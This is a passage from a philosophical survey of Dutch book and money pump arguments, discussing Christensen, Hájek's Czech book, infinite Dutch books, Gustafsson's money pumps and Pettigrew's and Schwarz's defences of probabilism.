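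In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, Christensen concedes that the usual match between credences and odds presupposes coherence, a point Rabinowicz also makes. He replies that even people who know nothing about the laws of probability can find the match natural. For this agent, however, there are two natural ways to match odds to credences, and only one exposes her to a loss.

Christensen's approach also limits which sure losses count as evidence of inconsistency. The agent who feared brainwashing was certain to lose to the persistent bookie, but the bets were acceptable by her credences on two different days. It can be rational to distrust the beliefs one will have after brainwashing, drugs or mental illness, so a conflict between her credences on those days need not be an inconsistency. Skyrms and Armendt defend some diachronic arguments by applying them to an agent's present plan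 for revising her beliefs. Such a plan can conflict with her other present attitudes, but an agent who merely fears brainwashing has not made one.

### From preferences to credences

Christensen's objection doesn't affect money pump arguments, because they don't assume any link between credences and preferences. Even if the two can vary independently, the candidate with cyclic preferences still has the fault that the argument is meant to reveal.

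But her cycle doesn't involve the kind of contradiction that Lewis and Armendt find in the Dutch book. She compares three different pairs of contracts and never puts two values on the same contract. If her preferences were transitive, she would prefer A to itself, but the money pump argument can't assume transitivity because that is what it has to defend. Armendt suggests that one could also read the money pump as an illustration, assuming that the agent's preferences stay the same over time. It would then have to illustrate some other fault, such as preferring another contract to whichever one she chooses, which is the fault that Gustafsson's single-choice argument relies on.

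Maher wanted to abandon Dutch books and base probabilism on a representation theorem. According to such a theorem, if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, one can describe her as maximizing expected utility with particular utilities and coherent credences.

A lottery shows how preferences alone can expose a violation of additivity. Suppose there are 100 tickets, and the bettor considers each equally likely to win. She is indifferent between getting $100 if h is true and getting $100 if one of tickets 1 to 30 wins. She is also indifferent between the same prize on k and on tickets 31 to 60. But she treats a prize on "h or k" as equivalent to a prize on tickets 1 to 50. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms rule this out. One of them, the sure-thing principle, says that if two options have the same result when some event happens, the agent's preference between them must depend only on their results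 when it doesn't. Together with transitivity and the other axioms, this implies that she should treat the prize on "h or k" as equivalent to a prize on tickets 1 to 60, but she prefers having 60 tickets to having 50. The example doesn't require a bookie or adding up the prices of separate bets.

If money pumps could establish all the axioms, a defender might then use the theorem to argue from preferences to probabilism. Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend several axioms of expected-utility theory besides the ban on cycles. But his options have specified probabilities, such as a 30% chance of contract A and a 70% chance of contract B. Preferences among such options can show how much an agent values each contract but not her credence in h, because those probabilities are part of the options and already obey the laws of probability. The bettor could satisfy all of Gustafsson's axioms and still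 have credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5.

To complete the route, someone would need money pumps for axioms like Savage's, in which prizes depend on events without stated probabilities. Some axioms seem unsuited to money pump arguments because their main purpose is to make the theorem work. Richard Jeffrey wrote of one axiom in his theory that it "is there because we need it". Armendt expects that critics who deny that the values of bets must add up would also reject the sure-thing principle, so the dispute over the package principle would become a dispute over the sure-thing principle.

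Even if we grant all the axioms, the theorem would show only that an agent's preferences look like those of someone with coherent credences. Maher responds by treating credences and utilities as devices for interpreting preferences. On his view, if coherent credences fit someone's preferences perfectly, then those are her credences.

Christensen rejects this step for the same reason that he rejects de Finetti's definition. People use credences to explain much more than choices. A job applicant's low confidence makes her sad, an athlete's low confidence makes him play badly, and patients often improve because they are confident that their pills work. The credences that best explain all of this may not be the ones that best fit a person's preferences. Lyle Zynda (2000) showed that preferences don't even determine a unique set of credences. For instance, replacing every credence p with 9p +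 1 turns certainty into 10 and impossibility into 1. The new numbers violate the probability axioms, but with a suitably adjusted rule for weighing outcomes, they yield the same preferences.

Christensen keeps the representation theorem but replaces Maher's definition with a norm he calls Informed Preference. An ideally rational agent prefers winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true if and only if she is more confident of B than of A. Actual people may violate this norm, and so may beings who have credences but no preferences. But if ideally rational agents obey both the norm and the preference axioms, the theorem constrains their credences. As in his account of the Dutch book, Christensen treats defective preferences as a symptom of defective beliefs. He leaves open which argument is more persuasive. The argument from the representation theorem applies to any rational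 agent but requires disputed preference axioms, while the Dutch book argument doesn't need them but applies directly only to simple agents.

Informed Preference also has the advantage of comparing prizes, so no one has to decide which odds match a credence. But it constrains only the order of an agent's credences. Someone with Zynda's altered credences ranks every proposition as a coherent person does, so she satisfies the norm while violating the axioms. Christensen could call this a mere difference of scale, which is how Armendt treats the rule that no credence exceeds 1. But in Christensen's original example, the agent is more confident of P than of "P or Q", which puts the two propositions in the wrong order, and no change of scale will correct that.

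## Hájek on whether exploitability shows that beliefs are irrational

Armendt and Christensen disagree about where the fault lies, but both take a sure loss to reveal one. Hájek doubts that it always does. In his survey, he sets out the usual argument in four premises:

1. An agent's credences match her betting prices.
2. The Dutch Book theorem is true.
3. If there is a Dutch book at her prices, a bookie could make her lose whatever happens.
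4. If a bookie could do that, she is irrational.

The first conclusion is that anyone with incoherent credences is irrational. The second is that she is epistemically irrational, meaning that her beliefs are flawed as beliefs and not only as guides to profitable action. Probabilists want the second conclusion, but getting there from the first takes a further step. Hájek accepts premise 2 but objects to the other three. He would also add the converse theorem as a premise.

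### Betting prices and sure losses

Premise 1 fails when making a bet affects what the bet is about. Schwarz's *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018) gives the example of an agent who is confident that she will buy no bets today. She shouldn't pay much for a bet that she will buy none, because buying it would make her lose. Hájek adapts another example from Howson. Someone may think it unlikely that he would ever find out if the CIA were spying on him. Yet he should value a bet that he will find out, with a refund if there is no spying, because he could learn that the bet was on only by finding out about the spying, which would win him the bet.

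A defender could loosen the link between credences and prices, but then a rule for prices may not apply to credences. Measuring the stakes in utility rather than money would solve the problem of the agent who needs a dollar for the bus. But philosophers usually define utility through a representation theorem, and Hájek points out that such a theorem already provides an argument for probabilism, which would make the Dutch book argument redundant.

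Premise 3 mentions a bookie who may not exist. Hájek compares the threat to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face it, but that is no reason to stay away if it is unlikely enough. An agent may likewise rightly think that there are no such bookies in her neighborhood. The premise also relies on the package principle, which can fail even for someone who values every dollar equally. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour would make him less confident of winning a bet on her mood. A defender can't simply exclude such cases, because an agent might violate the axioms only in those cases, and probabilism condemns every violation.

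Premise 4 is too broad. Someone without the astronomical evidence would be right to be less than certain that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same body, even though both are Venus and a bet that they are different could not possibly win. Two blameless people can also lose jointly. If Jack has credence 0.3 in rain and Jill has 0.4, a third person can buy a $1 bet on rain from Jack for 30 cents, sell one to Jill for 40, and keep 10 cents. And a sure loss isn't always the worst choice, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars, and coherent agents could be making that worse mistake.

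An agent can also be incoherent without being exploitable if her buying price may be lower than her selling price. No bookie can exploit someone who would never pay anything for a $1 bet or sell one for less than $1. Cedric Smith showed in 1961 that separate buying and selling prices can avoid sure loss while violating the laws of probability.

### The Czech book

Hájek's best-known objection grants that sure losses are bad. In "Scotching Dutch Books?" (2005) and "Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?" (2008), he argues that the Dutch Book theorem alone supports probabilism no more than it supports the opposite view.

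The bettor in the earlier example prices h at 30 cents, k at 30 cents and "h or k" at 50. If she reverses her three bets, selling those on h and on k and buying the one on "h or k", she receives 60 cents and pays 50. If she then owes a dollar on h or on k, she wins it back on "h or k", so she gains 10 cents whatever happens. Hájek calls such a set of bets a Czech book.

Reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns it into a Czech book, which guarantees the agent a gain, so incoherent agents are open to both. For the same reason, coherent agents are open to neither, as long as they consider every bet exactly fair. Someone could therefore argue equally well that rationality requires incoherent credences, because only incoherent credences make a guaranteed gain possible. Hájek finds similar mirror images of three other arguments for probabilism, including the one from representation theorems.

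Hájek repairs the argument by considering bets that are fair or better, since agents accept bargains as well as fair bets. A coherent agent will pay 80 cents for a $1 bet on a tautology and gain 20 cents for certain, so sure gains are no longer limited to incoherent agents. With finitely many bets, only incoherent agents still face sure losses, because the proof of the converse theorem also works for bets that are better than fair.

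The coherent agent can profit from the Czech book too. If her price for "h or k" is 60 cents and her other two prices are 30 cents each, she will make the same three trades, because she can buy the bet on "h or k" for 50 cents, which is less than it is worth to her. An agent with other coherent prices might refuse one of the trades on its own, but she would accept all three as a package, since a package that is certain to pay 10 cents is worth 10 cents on any coherent credences.

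This restores the asymmetry, but only as a claim about which losses and gains are possible. It doesn't follow that incoherent people end up poorer. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz imagines a Frenchman who richly rewards people with incoherent beliefs. His existence would make those beliefs useful without making them rational, so a defender of the Dutch book argument has to explain why the Dutchman's existence would affect whether they are rational if the Frenchman's doesn't.

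### A mirror image for cyclic preferences

Hájek's idea can be extended from credences to cyclic preferences, although the extension is not his. Suppose that each exchange in the 1955 pump is worth exactly $20 to the candidate. She is then indifferent between keeping her current contract and paying $20 to move from A to C, from C to B, or from B to A. She is also indifferent between keeping it and accepting $20 to move in the opposite direction. A dean could run the three exchanges backward, giving her $20 to trade A for B, $20 to trade B for C, and $20 to trade C for A. She considers each exchange fair, and she ends up with her original contract and $60 more.

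Bargains break this symmetry too. The dean can enrich a candidate whose preferences contain no cycle by handing her $20. But suppose that her ranking is transitive, so that if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z. If she accepts only exchanges that give her something she ranks at least as high as what she gives up, any finite number of them will leave her with something she ranks at least as high as what she started with. She does not rank A minus $20 at least as high as A, so no finite pump can take her from A to A minus $20. This is a counterpart for preferences of the Converse Dutch Book theorem.

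The absence of cycles would not be enough for this result. An agent could be indifferent between A and B, and between B and A less $20, but prefer A to A less $20. She has no cycle of strict preferences, yet she would willingly exchange A for B and then B for A less $20. Transitivity rules out such preferences, and Gustafsson defends it with separate money pumps.

### Whether coherent agents avoid inconsistency

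Armendt would say that the argument doesn't depend on the bookie's profit. On his reading, premises 3 and 4 are replaced by the claims that an agent open to a Dutch book values the same thing in two ways, and that doing so is irrational. A Czech book is then no defense of incoherence, because the bettor makes the same mistake when she thinks the three reversed bets are worth nothing although they are certain to pay 10 cents.

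Hájek questions whether this mistake is a logical inconsistency. Having two evaluations instead of one might be mere inconstancy, as when a golfer plays inconsistently. The agent may also have failed to notice that two descriptions are logically equivalent, which is an oversight rather than a contradiction. He concedes that this may not matter much, since an ideally rational agent would avoid both failings.

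Hájek also doubts the argument because nobody has proved its converse, that coherent agents are free of all inconsistent attitudes. If coherent agents had such attitudes too, a wish to avoid inconsistency would be no reason to be coherent. The theorem of Kemeny and Lehman shows only that no Dutch book can be made against coherent agents. The candidate with cyclic preferences, for example, may have coherent credences.

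That standard seems too high. Hájek allows that a weaker converse may be enough: that people who obey a rule can escape the fault, even if some of them don't. Armendt can also limit his claim to divided-mind inconsistency. An agent who values bets by their expected payoff, using coherent credences, never has this inconsistency with finitely many bets, because the expectation depends only on what she receives in each case. The narrower converse therefore holds if we assume that she values bets in this way.

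### Infinite books and infinite pumps

Even coherent agents seem exploitable when they face infinitely many offers. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding", imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as many pieces as possible. For each piece, she does better by taking it, whatever she does about the others. But if she takes them all, she loses what she values most. They conclude that an agent can consistently like each of infinitely many bets and dislike the whole set, so a rational agent can be open to an infinite Dutch book.

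Eve's example has no probabilities in it. Vann McGee's "An Airtight Dutch Book" (1999) has a bettor whose credences are exactly what they should be for repeated tosses of a fair coin. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, writes out the bets. The first four have these results, in pounds:

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total of all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
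| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected gain of £1. Bet 3, for example, loses £12 with probability 1/4 and wins £32 with probability 1/8, which gives −3 + 4 = 1. The later bets follow the same pattern with larger stakes. If tails first comes up on the tenth toss, bet 10 wins a large sum and bet 11 loses the same amount. The bettor therefore expects to gain £n from the first n bets but is certain to lose £1 on the whole series.

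McGee concluded that someone who faces infinitely many bets and whose utilities have no upper limit has no rational plan available. Hájek thinks one could equally conclude that being open to a Dutch book is not always a sign of irrationality. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew (2020) agrees with Hájek's alternative for books of infinitely many bets, and so rejects the Dutch book argument for countable additivity.

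Lopez-Wild replies that Pettigrew gives up too soon, because the problem comes from the unlimited stakes, not the number of bets. The reply uses a theorem by the statistician David Freedman, who showed that if the running total of gains and losses must stay within a fixed limit, countably additive credences are safe from infinite Dutch books, but credences that violate countable additivity are not. This limit rules out McGee's Dutch book but still allows the one against the agent who sells a bet on every lottery ticket for nothing, since she never owes more than $1.

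Lopez-Wild's version of the restriction is less successful. It allows an infinite set of bets only if the expected payoff of the first n bets approaches that of the whole set as n grows. The lottery seller's credences give any finite number of her sales an expected payoff of zero, but the whole set loses $1 for certain. The condition would therefore exclude the Dutch book that is supposed to show that she is irrational. Freedman's limit avoids this problem, but it doesn't help Eve, because her penalty depends on taking infinitely many pieces and is not a sum of gains and losses on single pieces.

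Gustafsson considers the corresponding threat to money pump arguments. An agent starts with A, and an exploiter offers her A plus some money, then A plus more money, and so on without end. She can stop at any point and keep what she has. If she accepts every offer, she must return all the money and pay extra. Her preferences are transitive and entirely sensible, yet each offer seems worth accepting.

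Gustafsson argues that an agent with foresight would not accept every offer. Suppose rationality required her to. At the first offer, she would foresee that accepting leads to A less the payment, while refusing leaves her with A. She should then refuse, which contradicts the supposition. To show that accepting every offer is not even permissible, he adds a stronger rule that it is irrational to choose an option that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to.

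This extends the preference-side converse to infinite series, but it needs stronger assumptions than the finite version, which holds even for an agent who never looks ahead. In the infinite case, the agent must know the whole series of offers, trust herself to choose rationally later, and accept the stronger rule. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne hold that an agent who can't bind herself to a plan or influence her later choices must accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't assume she can do either.

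His argument also doesn't determine where she should stop. If she planned to stop after a billion offers, she would have no reason to stop then, since the next offer would be better still. He tentatively suggests that she should keep A from the start. She would then forgo a sure gain, so he has to treat exploitation but not forgone gains as a sign of irrationality.

Foresight is less useful for separating coherent bettors from incoherent ones. McGee's bettor can look at the whole series of bets and refuse it, but Schick's bettor can do the same with her three bets. The contrast is clearer for preferences, because Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump exploits the candidate with cyclic preferences even though she looks ahead.

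### One fault or many

Hájek ends his survey without settling on one account of what Dutch books reveal. Inconsistent evaluation is a plausible diagnosis for some of them but not for McGee's, and losing money to a bookie is hardly a fault in one's beliefs. If there are several kinds of irrationality, a Dutch book shows at best that an agent is irrational in one respect. She may be doing as well as possible in every other respect, and may even have no better option overall.

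The problem is worse because philosophers have also used Dutch book arguments to defend the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence. Suppose an agent follows that rule but violates additivity. The converse theorem for the revision rule seems to imply that she can't be exploited, while the Dutch Book theorem implies that she can. Each converse theorem must therefore assume that the agent also obeys all the other rules, and Hájek wonders how any theorem could state that assumption precisely.

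Pettigrew (2018) defends a limited conclusion in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*. He says that credences have two jobs, to represent the world and to guide action. The Dutch book argument concerns only the second, and he leaves the first to a separate argument about accuracy. His first premise, Ramsey's Thesis, is that an agent is required to pay any price below her credence times the stake for a bet, and to refuse any higher price. The second is the Dutch Book theorem. The third, the Domination Thesis, is that credences are irrational if they require a series of choices that is certain to leave the agent worse off than another series would. The argument needs only decisions that she might face, so it doesn't matter whether bookies exist.

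Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that agents should maximize expected utility rather than follow Ramsey's Thesis, even if their credences are incoherent. Pettigrew's example is Cináed, who has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. Ramsey's Thesis requires him to sell for £65 a bet that pays £100 if it rains. But his expected payoff from selling is 0.6 × (−£35) + 0.2 × £65 = −£8, so on Hedden's view he should not sell.

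Pettigrew responds that both rules are permissible. He then strengthens the Domination Thesis to condemn credences that merely permit a series of choices certain to be worse than another. In support, he describes Dima and Esther, who both have credence 0 that it won't rain. Dima's credence that it will rain is 0.01, and Esther's is 0.99. Maximizing expected utility would require both to pay £99 for a £100 bet on rain, because neither gives any weight to losing. But surely Dima may refuse. Pettigrew concedes that other cases favor Hedden. For example, someone with credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation shouldn't have to pay £98 for a £100 bet on the proposition.

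This answers the objection about missing bookies, but it gives up Hájek's second conclusion, that the agent is epistemically irrational. It also doesn't answer Schick's objection, since Ramsey's Thesis determines what she must pay for each bet regardless of what other bets she holds. Since Pettigrew rejects infinite Dutch books as evidence of irrationality, the Domination Thesis can't apply to every infinite series of choices.

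Schwarz tries to establish the second conclusion. He imagines a counterpart of the incoherent agent with the same credences but unusual desires. Whenever someone offers her a bet, she cares only about the money she will make on it, and she always maximizes expected utility. She accepts a Dutch book and loses money she could have kept. Her desires are odd but not irrational, and her way of choosing is sound, so the fault must be in her credences. Whether credences are epistemically rational doesn't depend on what their owner wants, so the original agent's credences are at fault too. This argument gives Christensen a reason to extend his verdict from simple agents to everyone else.

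Schwarz sets aside bets that affect their own subject matter. The counterpart in his argument bets only on propositions in which her credence doesn't change when she buys or sells a bet. He assumes that if the laws of probability hold for these credences, they hold for all credences. This assumption is an answer to Hájek's worry about violations that occur only in awkward cases, though Schwarz would like a better one.

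Hedden's objection is more damaging to Schwarz's argument than to Pettigrew's. An incoherent agent who maximizes expected utility can escape the Dutch book, as the agent with credence 1/3 in both P and not-P did. Schwarz needs the counterpart in his argument to use her credences as betting prices instead, so he would have to add something like Ramsey's Thesis.

Schwarz is himself unhappy with the premise that it is irrational for the counterpart to make choices that together guarantee a loss. She is stipulated to care only about the bet in front of her, not about her total wealth. If she did care about the total, the premise would be compelling, but then Schwarz would have to explain why she accepts all three bets. Skyrms's persistent bookie is such an explanation in the case of the rule about revising credences, but Schwarz finds that it doesn't carry over to additivity.
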